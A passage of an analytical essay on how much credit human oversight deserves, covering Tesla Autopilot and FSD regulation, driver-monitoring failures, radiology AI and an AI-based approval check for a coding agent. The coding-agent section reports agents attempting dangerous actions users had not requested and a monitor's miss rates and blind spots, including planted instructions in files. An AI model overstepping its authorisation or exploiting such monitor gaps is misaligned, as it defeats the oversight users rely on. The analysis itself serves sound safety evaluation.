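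These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged, without defeating the safeguards. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier", because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to turn on and had few limits on where it would run. Most rival systems let a driver nudge the wheel and then resumed steering, whereas Autopilot resisted the nudge and switched its steering off, which may discourage drivers from taking part at all. The agency concluded that the mismatch between the weak checks and the permissive system "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", and that misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones.

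The agency reached this conclusion without showing that Autopilot made driving more dangerous on average, which it could not have shown from these records. Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA relied instead on evidence that hazards were in plain view, drivers did not react, and rivals had better safeguards. That evidence is enough to support a finding about design, but not to calculate a crash rate for inattentive drivers, because nobody knows how many hours they drove without crashing.

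In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2.03 million US cars with Autopilot for a software update. NHTSA did not seek a ban, nor did Tesla accept one. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes in the update. Tesla made the alerts larger on some models and tightened the attention checks just after activation and near traffic controls off the highway. Drivers repeatedly cut off for inattention would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting, meant to reduce confusion, under which overriding the steering would also cancel the speed control.

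In April 2024, on the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the update worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal crashes of the kind seen before. In a preliminary test with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference in when the old and new software began warning drivers. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

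Twenty crashes mean little unless we know how far the updated cars had travelled, and NHTSA asked Tesla for that distance week by week. It also asked how many warnings and suspensions each car had received. With those figures the agency could see whether the problem lies with a small group of drivers who get most of the suspensions, or with ordinary lapses, with nearly everyone getting one now and then. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update by January 2026. That is an excellent rate for a recall, but drivers can still look at their phones in a car with the new software.

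In October 2025 NHTSA began examining cases in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Some of them gave drivers little notice or opportunity to intervene, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). If an error leaves no time to react, even the most attentive overseer can't prevent it, so a system can fail whether it is judged by its best overseers or its worst.

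### The IIHS safeguard ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has turned part of the tail standard into a test that doesn't require crashes. Its engineers imitate inattentive drivers and record how the car responds. They look down, take their hands off the wheel, cover their faces and block the camera's lens. When testing hands-free systems, they also hold a foam block about the size of a phone.

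IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) gives the timings for a car's response to an inattentive driver. Within 10 seconds of detecting inattention, the car should warn the driver in two ways at once, such as by sound and on the display. By 20 seconds it should add a third kind of warning or begin an emergency procedure. By 35 seconds it should be slowing down, and then it should call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the trip. Other tests check whether the driver has to start or confirm lane changes, and whether the system will run with seat belts unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off.

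Of the first 14 systems, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The best was Teammate, on the Lexus LS. When the test driver looked away while holding the foam block, Teammate gave a double warning after four seconds and began slowing the car after sixteen. Seven other systems gave no double warning in the first fifteen seconds. The two Tesla systems were running software from before the recall.

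These requirements also make the sleeping driver a more manageable problem for the maker. A system that doesn't monitor the driver has to drive safely alone for as long as the driver sleeps. One that slows down after 35 seconds only has to do so for a little over a kilometre at 70 mph, and then while it slows, though this is still dangerous if a stationary car is ahead.

The ratings show which safeguards a car has, but they don't measure how well those safeguards work on real drivers. An alarm may bring a driver's eyes back to the road without giving them time to understand what they see, and a driver who was looking at the road all along may have been thinking about something else. A good rating is therefore evidence of reasonable precautions, which matters for foreseeable misuse, but it can't replace a measured miss rate.

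### The Benavides verdict and the reckless driver

On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Two people were standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

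In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). Tesla's share is about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the regional federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

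Tesla told the trial court that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The objection is that a maker required to prevent every misuse it can imagine becomes the insurer of all its customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, gives the fullest version of this objection. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued the car should have had a camera watching the driver, a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber answers that none of these was customary in 2019, that braking for objects beside the road could cause rear-end collisions, and that almost any safety feature will lead someone to take more risks.

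Florida law, as the Chamber describes it, is narrower than that. Under one test, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Under the other, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Neither test covers misuse that nobody could sensibly have designed against. A driver reaching for a phone is highly foreseeable, so the dispute is over the alternative design. Safeguards that were "not customary" could still have been available, and General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways, since 2017. Whether either feature would have prevented this crash depends on whether McGee would have looked for the phone with Autopilot off. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, writes that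 he believed the system would protect him.

The split of fault partly answers the complaint about insurance, because an insurer pays for everything, whereas the jury left two thirds of the compensation to the driver. The punitive damages weaken this answer, since they raise Tesla's share of the total award to nearly three quarters. But a court could remove them and leave Tesla's 33% share of the fault in place, so they are not part of the case for the tail standard. That case rests more on the two people beside the parked car. It is fair to tell an injured driver who ignored the warnings that the risk was theirs to take. Benavides Leon and Angulo took no such risk, and under a rule that blames only the driver, victims like them get only what the driver can pay.

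### Whether the tail standard costs lives

Defenders of the average standard would press the Chamber's other objection, that Tesla might not have been liable at all if it had put no driver assistance in the car. If courts punish makers for the worst use of a helpful feature, makers may drop it, and the careful majority of drivers will lose the protection it gives them.

How much a strict standard would give up depends on the feature. IIHS finds little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, unlike proven features such as automatic emergency braking. After the NTSB investigated the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, its head said that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". The European Transport Safety Council quotes this in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, its protest against the Dutch approval of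 Full Self-Driving. If that is right, a strict standard for Level 2 systems would mostly give up convenience. This argument is weak for breast screening, where the MASAI trial of AI-supported screening found more cancers with far less reading, and withdrawing the software because of a few weak readers could harm patients.

A system that fails a tail standard also need not be withdrawn. The Autopilot recall left Autopilot in the cars. In the IIHS tests at least one system did well in every category, so the fixes existed, and some needed only a software update. A more likely drawback is that stricter monitoring changes who uses the system. In the earlier example, driving by hand causes 10 injuries per million hours, and the system causes 4 with attentive drivers and 20 with inattentive ones, for an average of 5.6. If monitoring shuts out the inattentive tenth, who then cause 10 driving by hand,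 the average falls to 4.6. But if the alarms also irritate attentive drivers so much that they switch the system off for a sixth of all driving, the average returns to 5.6.

Shutting out inattentive drivers can even make things worse. If those drivers cause 28 injuries per million hours when driving by hand, excluding them from the system raises the average to 6.4, and the people they hit are worse off than before. A tail limit that compares each group with its own injury rate when driving by hand would let those drivers keep the system. To apply that limit, a regulator has to know how the worst overseers perform without the system, which the Autopilot crash records don't show.

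## The case for giving human supervision little credit

Both the average standard and the tail standard need an estimate of how many errors people miss, and good estimates are rare. A third view avoids the need for one by requiring the maker to show that the system is safe enough even if the overseer catches almost nothing. Only the number of dangerous errors and the damage from each then matter. This is a demanding test. In the earlier example, overseers stop 875 of every 1,000 dangerous errors, so a maker who gets no credit for oversight has to cut the errors from 1,000 to 125 to end up with the same harm.

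### Oversight on paper

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals and concluded that they assume people have abilities they mostly lack. The weakest rules forbid only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by having someone click a button. Others rely on officials' freedom to override the algorithm, but officials often use it badly. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Police in London were too trusting, and judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. The strictest rules require "meaningful" oversight but don't define it. They usually call for officials to understand the algorithm, yet in some experiments explanations made people trust an algorithm's wrong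 answers more.

Green argues that staff struggle to oversee algorithms because noticing an algorithm's errors is harder than making the predictions themselves. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong.

Oversight rules can also make a poor tool easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. Green objects that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion doesn't fix the score's flaws. If the court hadn't relied on judges' discretion, it would have had to decide whether COMPAS was good enough to use.

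Radiologists in the MASAI trial spared many healthy women a false alarm by overruling the software, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But his remedy depends only on the weaker claim that agencies seldom check whether oversight works. He would presume that oversight is ineffective until the agency proposing it shows that it works, first in experiments and then by monitoring the tool in use.

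He would leave a decision mostly or wholly to an algorithm only if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it. Giving the overseer little credit can therefore be a reason to remove the AI rather than the overseer.

### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human overseer can protect a technology's reputation without making it safer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, so the technology still appears sound.

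One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had worked correctly by that standard, which left only the pilot to blame. Under a rule that gives the overseer no credit, handing control to someone unready for it would count as a system failure.

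In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

The argument that overseers take too much of the blame is about fairness, and it doesn't show how many crashes they prevent. A safety driver may be blamed too much for one death after preventing several others. Overseers also don't always take all the blame, as the Benavides verdict against Tesla showed.

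### Removing the overseer

Google acted on this reasoning early. In autumn 2012 it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commutes. They had signed a promise to watch the road at all times, and they knew they were on camera. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), from the Google project that became Waymo, describes one of them turning round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat. The company considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that would need no human intervention.

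Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) gives a slightly different history. It dates the filmed tests to 2013 and quotes Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, as saying that Google decided to drop the feature a couple of days after a tester fell asleep. By 2015 Google had a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals (Fortune, 2015).

Neither account gives the number of testers who lapsed, so the tests don't supply a miss rate. They do show serious inattention under favourable conditions, with cameras running and the drivers' employer watching. Waymo also cites research in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. A driver who had stopped paying attention would therefore have had little chance of preventing nearly half of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA timed. But Google had another motive, to carry people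 who can't drive, and it took on a much harder engineering problem, because software without a driver has to handle every hazard that an attentive driver would have caught.

Radiology companies have taken a smaller step by removing the radiologist only from scans that look clearly normal. In 2022, Oxipit announced in *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* that it had European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays with no abnormalities without a radiologist. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained certification to do the same in breast screening, where about 97% of images are normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms.

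The software has an easier task under this arrangement, because it can pass any doubtful scan to a person. Testing is also simpler, because the maker doesn't have to recruit a representative group of readers. If follow-up finds no cancer in 30,000 mammograms that the software cleared, the maker can be 95% confident that it misses cancer in fewer than one of every 10,000 mammograms it clears. Smaller studies can't rule out rare misses. Researchers in the Copenhagen region tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients and used the readings of radiologists who had not seen its results as the reference. Even if the software had cleared all 1,529 without a mistake, its true miss rate could still have been one in 510.

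Clearing normal scans may even help radiologists read the rest. If six mammograms in 1,000 show cancer and the software correctly clears half of the total, the rate among the rest doubles to twelve in 1,000. As in the VIPER study, that should help radiologists catch more cancers, but with more false alarms. But the women whose scans the software clears lose a safeguard. A cancer it misses may go unnoticed until the woman's next screening or until she has symptoms. Vara therefore monitors the software's performance at each site and tracks changes in the mammography equipment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

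### Anthropic's automated approvals

Anthropic went further in August 2026 by giving most of the overseer's decisions to another AI model, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Anthropic's coding agent can read and search files without approval, and can take actions that match narrow rules set by the user. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later. A model from the same Claude family as the agent checks everything else, including system commands and requests to websites.

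The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the case before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could sway the model towards approval, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

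The check has more than twenty default rules against destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or destinations, and bypassing review on shared systems. It also considers what the user authorised. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete the copies on a shared server. At the August release, Anthropic described a category that the check should never approve, which includes sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand.

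When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user, the session ends.

The check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6%, so the second stage reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

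Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It calls automatic approval "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. That person may know that a job belongs to a colleague, or that a vague instruction was never meant to cover a deletion. But the advice relies on careful review where a mistake would do the most damage, and Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts. People may do better with fewer and larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, though they may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to safety.

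The experiment with paid testers showed that the average user compares less well with the automatic check than a careful user does. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

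### The limits of a machine check

A check that uses a model similar to the agent may miss the same errors the agent does. If both models misinterpret an instruction in the same way, for example, the check won't catch the mistake. Hiding the agent's explanations from the second model prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that both models would reach independently.

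In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. The miss rate on agents' own dangerous actions was higher, at 17%. Shared blind spots could explain the gap, but so could the small sample, the difficulty of judging consent, or differences between the versions tested. A better test would run the same dangerous actions past checks built on unrelated models and count how often all of them miss the same action.

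Replacing the overseer also leaves open who is responsible for harm. A robotaxi has no driver to blame for a crash, so responsibility falls more clearly on the company. But a coding agent still has a user, who started the task and may have had no chance to see the command that caused the damage. If that user remains responsible for everything the agent does, they are in Elish's crumple zone, blamed for harm they had even less control over than before.

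People can blame a system's maker for its failures, but it may take time before they do. Elish describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. Its operators had no way to see the fault. The accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose, and the press then blamed the computer. A company that removes the overseer therefore needs another way to learn of failures quickly.

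### AI as a backup for people

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) proposes the opposite, using imperfect AI to catch what people miss. Radpour objects to a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratory use because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. That score measures a model working alone. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI independently misses 30%, both would miss the same hazard only 6% of the time. The reduction is larger for a tired researcher who misses half the hazards, from 50% to 15%.

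Independence is a strong assumption. Let p be the person's miss rate, q the AI's, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they are independent. Then

share missed by both = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

| | Person alone | With AI, ρ = 0 | With AI, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested researcher | 20% | 6% | 15% |
| Tired researcher | 50% | 15% | 26% |

The AI still helps when its misses overlap with the researcher's, but much less. The table also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning and stays as careful as before. If having a backup made the rested researcher miss two thirds of hazards instead of 20%, the pair would still miss 20% even with independent errors, so adding the AI would not reduce the share of hazards missed. Radpour recognises both problems and recommends measuring how the errors overlap and whether people act on the warnings.

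He cites some evidence that the pair can work, from a medical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. It probably matters who does the work first. A researcher who plans an experiment and then gets a warning from the AI has already thought about the problem. A driver watching a car steer itself has much less to do, so the same pair of miss rates may be harder to achieve.

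The formula applies equally to a person backing up a machine, and Anthropic's experiment gives an early result. The human testers blocked 14% of all the dangerous commands but only six of the 116 (about 5%) that the automated check let through, so they were less effective on the commands where their review mattered most.

### Evidence for zero, partial or full credit

Green and Radpour begin from different assumptions, but both want tests of people and AI working together. A regulator could use such tests to decide how much a maker may count human oversight towards its system's safety.

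Human supervision should get no credit by default if nobody has tested how well it works. It should also get none for errors that leave the overseer no time to react, or that the overseer lacks the information to recognise. The maker then has to show that the system, with any automated checks, is safe enough without human supervision. A coding agent could meet that standard for work on disposable files but fail it for work on a live customer database, where an error can do much more damage.

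To earn partial credit, the maker would plant errors in ordinary work and count how many of them the overseers stop, once the overseers have used the system long enough to trust it. These should be the kinds of errors that get past the machine's own checks. The credit should also allow for chance. If overseers stop 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, their true rate could still plausibly be just under 70%. A cautious regulator would therefore credit them with stopping about 70%, which would allow the machine about three times as many dangerous errors as zero credit would. If only a few people handled the 50 errors, differences between overseers would lower the figure further.

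Giving human supervision full credit would mean relying on people to stop almost every dangerous error. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of these errors, a maker would need a test in which people caught all of about 300 planted errors, with enough people and working conditions to represent real use. The results from driving, radiology and coding fall far short of that standard, and to meet it, a maker would have to control who supervises the system and how they work.

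## The case for setting and enforcing conditions on overseers

A fourth view treats a system's overseers as part of its design. The maker or operator decides who may supervise the system, trains them, monitors how well they do it, and withdraws the system from people who lapse. A regulator's approval covers the system only while those conditions hold. Airlines already choose who supervises their automation, and regulators approve an airliner for pilots who have trained on that type of aircraft and pass regular checks, so nobody has to assess how safe it would be with untrained people at the controls.

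Perfect enforcement would lower the average miss rate in the earlier example to 5%, while enforcement that removed half of the inattentive use would lower it only to 8.9%. The approach therefore depends less on guessing how many customers will be inattentive and more on whether the enforcement works, and enforcement requires more than an instruction in the owner's manual.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

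On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel in towns and on rural roads as well as on motorways, but they remain legally responsible for the car. EU rules did not allow such a system, so RDW used an exemption procedure for new technology, which requires the applicant to show that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require.

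RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment. RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including on busy city streets and in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with FSD Supervised, and compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not. RDW's own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

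RDW's safety claim rests on supervision of the driver. In April, RDW wrote that "continuous strict monitoring" made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In June, it made the weaker claim that the system was "at least as safe". Both times, RDW compared the system with other assistance systems, not with an attentive person driving unaided.

Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver looks away, the car gives visual, audible and haptic (touch) alerts. If those fail, it returns the steering to the driver, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it should come to a controlled stop, according to The Next Web (2026). Persistently inattentive drivers temporarily lose the feature. Before first using it, owners must complete a tutorial in the car and pass a quiz. InsideEVs reports that the quiz tests whether they understand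 when the system is on and that they are accountable for what the car does. RDW has told Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of yearly for now.

These conditions control how people behave in the car much more than who gets to drive it. Any owner of a compatible Tesla can pass a quiz about responsibility, and the people most likely to cause harm may know the rules and still stop paying attention after a month.

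Some of the evidence also comes from an unusual group of overseers. Tesla reports that in over 90% of lane changes by its engineering cars in the EU, the driver made at least one relevant check, such as looking in a mirror, before the car crossed the line. Tesla concludes that the system does not make drivers complacent during lane changes. But it was those drivers' job to watch the system. The result would be good evidence for a system restricted to professional test drivers, but it is much weaker evidence about an owner driving home from work.

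### What 24 million kilometres can exclude

In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million km since the approval "without any relevant incidents". A calculation known as the rule of three shows how much that can tell us. If incidents happen at random, at a rate of r per million km, the probability of none in 24 million km is e^(−24r). The highest rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing none is given by

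e^(−24r) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/24 = 0.125 per million km

or one incident per 8 million km. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than this.

That is a useful limit for ordinary collisions but not for deaths. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so we would expect about 0.12 deaths in 24 million km of ordinary traffic. A system ten times as deadly would have had a 30% chance of covering the same distance without a death. To show with 95% confidence that the system is no deadlier than ordinary traffic, Tesla's customers would have to drive about 600 million km without a death.

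Even the limit of one per 8 million km is uncertain, because RDW does not define a relevant incident or say that the system was on for the whole distance. If it was on for half, the limit is one per 4 million km. The driving also took place in the first weeks of use, before most owners had much time to grow complacent. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reports that by 1 December RDW had recorded no incident that required its intervention. This covers a longer period, but an incident can matter without requiring a regulator to step in.

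Records of warnings and suspensions, like those NHTSA requested for Autopilot, would be a quicker way than crash data to check whether the conditions are working. If 1% of 40,000 drivers lost the feature each month, RDW would have 400 cases a month to study, even before a first serious crash. It could see whether those drivers pay more attention after they get the feature back.

### The European dispute

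The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road-safety organisation, challenged the approval within a week. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asks how the car judges that hands are available, what it does if the driver is holding a phone, and how much hands-off driving slows reactions. It also asks how RDW assessed overreliance and foreseeable misuse over days, weeks and months.

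In a letter to transport ministers in June, ETSC (2026) accepted that driver monitoring can reduce overreliance but added, "Nothing yet shows it removes it." That is too much to ask, since no safeguard removes overreliance entirely and a system could be safe enough with some left. ETSC's request for evidence from months of ordinary use is fairer, because professional test drivers can't provide it. RDW replies that it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the monitoring is as strict as RDW believes.

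Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). RDW answered that it had validated Tesla's data and done its own extensive testing.

The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), views the system positively overall and considers that it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. But Traficom also calls monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management", and doubts whether drivers can always intervene in time. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to move them to it first, and the wheel may be turning. If that takes half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres, and making drivers watch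 the road doesn't shorten this delay.

Other governments have put more weight on legal responsibility. Just Auto reports that an Estonian official was worried about speeding but said Estonia had approved the system because drivers retain responsibility. Responsibility gives drivers a reason to pay attention, but some look away even at the risk of dying in a crash, so someone has to check that they are watching. It is less clear who does this when other countries recognise the Dutch approval. ETSC (2026) notes that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes independently. RDW has said that if something happened in another country, it would discuss it with the authorities there.

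Pressure from France, Germany and others led Tesla to tighten its driver monitoring and to let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved a set of changes, including the speed cap, on 3 November. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that EU-wide approval requires further safety changes.

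EU member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France had been one of the most vocal critics, but its transport minister announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system's deployment there. A rejection would invalidate the approvals already granted by the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries.

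The vote matters beyond Tesla. If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must adapt the general rules, and Traficom expects the technology to be open to every manufacturer after about two years. A regulator's confidence in one company's monitoring would then be of little use unless the rules specify how strict the monitoring must be. The UN has separately endorsed rules for assisted driving under which the car checks that the driver is looking ahead, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. Two crashes in the United States show that this check can miss a lot.

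### How two drivers satisfied BlueCruise

The cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia both had a camera watching the driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains why the cameras did not prevent the crashes.

BlueCruise's camera sits on top of the steering column. Software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwell. Only looking at the windshield counts as attentive. When the driver's eyes leave it, a timer starts, and after five seconds the car gives a warning. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent and the car eventually brakes. But a forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

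The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before impact, his eyes moved like this:

| Looking at | Duration | Timer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, yet the timer never got a third of the way to a warning. The software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for a whole journey without a warning, while watching the road only 4% of the time. At the speed of the San Antonio car, the car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

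A shorter timer would not have been enough, because each of his glances at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA recommends for screens and other devices in cars. But the NTSB estimates that he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, requires a warning after ten seconds of looking away within any 30, and the driver must look ahead for two full seconds to reset the clock. None of his last three glances at the road would have reset it. Even a better timer might not have saved the other driver, since BlueCruise warned the man using it eight seconds before the crash and he went back to the screen.

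In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking towards the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. A single image from two seconds before impact showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another driver sit in the same position in an identical model and look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. BlueCruise classed his gaze as "Front Windshield" both times. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see the space between the top of the wheel and the windshield. A driver looking at a phone there is also looking in almost the same direction as one watching the road.

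The driver was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She was driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. BlueCruise's camera could not detect impairment, and the system allowed her to drive at that speed. BlueCruise did restrict hands-free driving to mapped highways, which the NTSB considers a useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on the driver's cooperation.

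The investigation also found that Ford's owner's manual did not specifically mention a limitation of BlueCruise's cruise control. Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford did not expect it to recognise a stationary car reliably at highway speed at night. The driver was therefore the main safeguard against the hazard that caused both crashes. Training should at least tell overseers which errors they are expected to catch.

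NTSB (2026) has recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car. The monitor would have to add up short glances away from the road over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and warn the driver soon enough to keep those glances short. NTSB has made the same recommendation to Ford for its new vehicles.

### Whether monitoring measures attention

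A critic can accept all of those improvements and still object that the camera measures compliance rather than attention, because a driver looking at the road may be thinking about something else. Drivers may also learn how little they have to do to make a reminder stop.

Suppose a driver looks away 10% of the time and misses every hazard that appears then. For another 20% of the time, the driver faces the road but is thinking about something else, and misses half. For the remaining 70%, the driver is attentive and misses 5%. The overall miss rate is 23.5%. Suppose perfect monitoring then keeps the driver's eyes always on the road. If the driver is attentive for all of the recovered time, the miss rate falls to 14%. If the driver spends all of it thinking about something else, the miss rate falls only to 18.5%.

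Compliance is therefore worth enforcing, but a regulator shouldn't treat a compliant driver as an attentive one. In this example, no gaze monitor could get the miss rate below 14%, because most of the remaining misses come from drivers who are already looking at the road. RDW's argument from strict monitoring would be stronger with a measurement of how many hazards monitored drivers catch. Since nobody can leave a stationary car on a motorway as a test, a maker could use a test track or simulator, preferably with people who have used the system for months.

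Designers can also keep drivers involved in the driving instead of only monitoring them. The NTSB cites research in which sharing the steering between car and driver made the car follow its lane less precisely but improved the driver's engagement. BlueCruise lets drivers make small steering corrections without switching it off. Neither driver was doing this in the moments before the crashes, so allowing drivers to steer does not ensure that they will.

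### Conditions in other kinds of work

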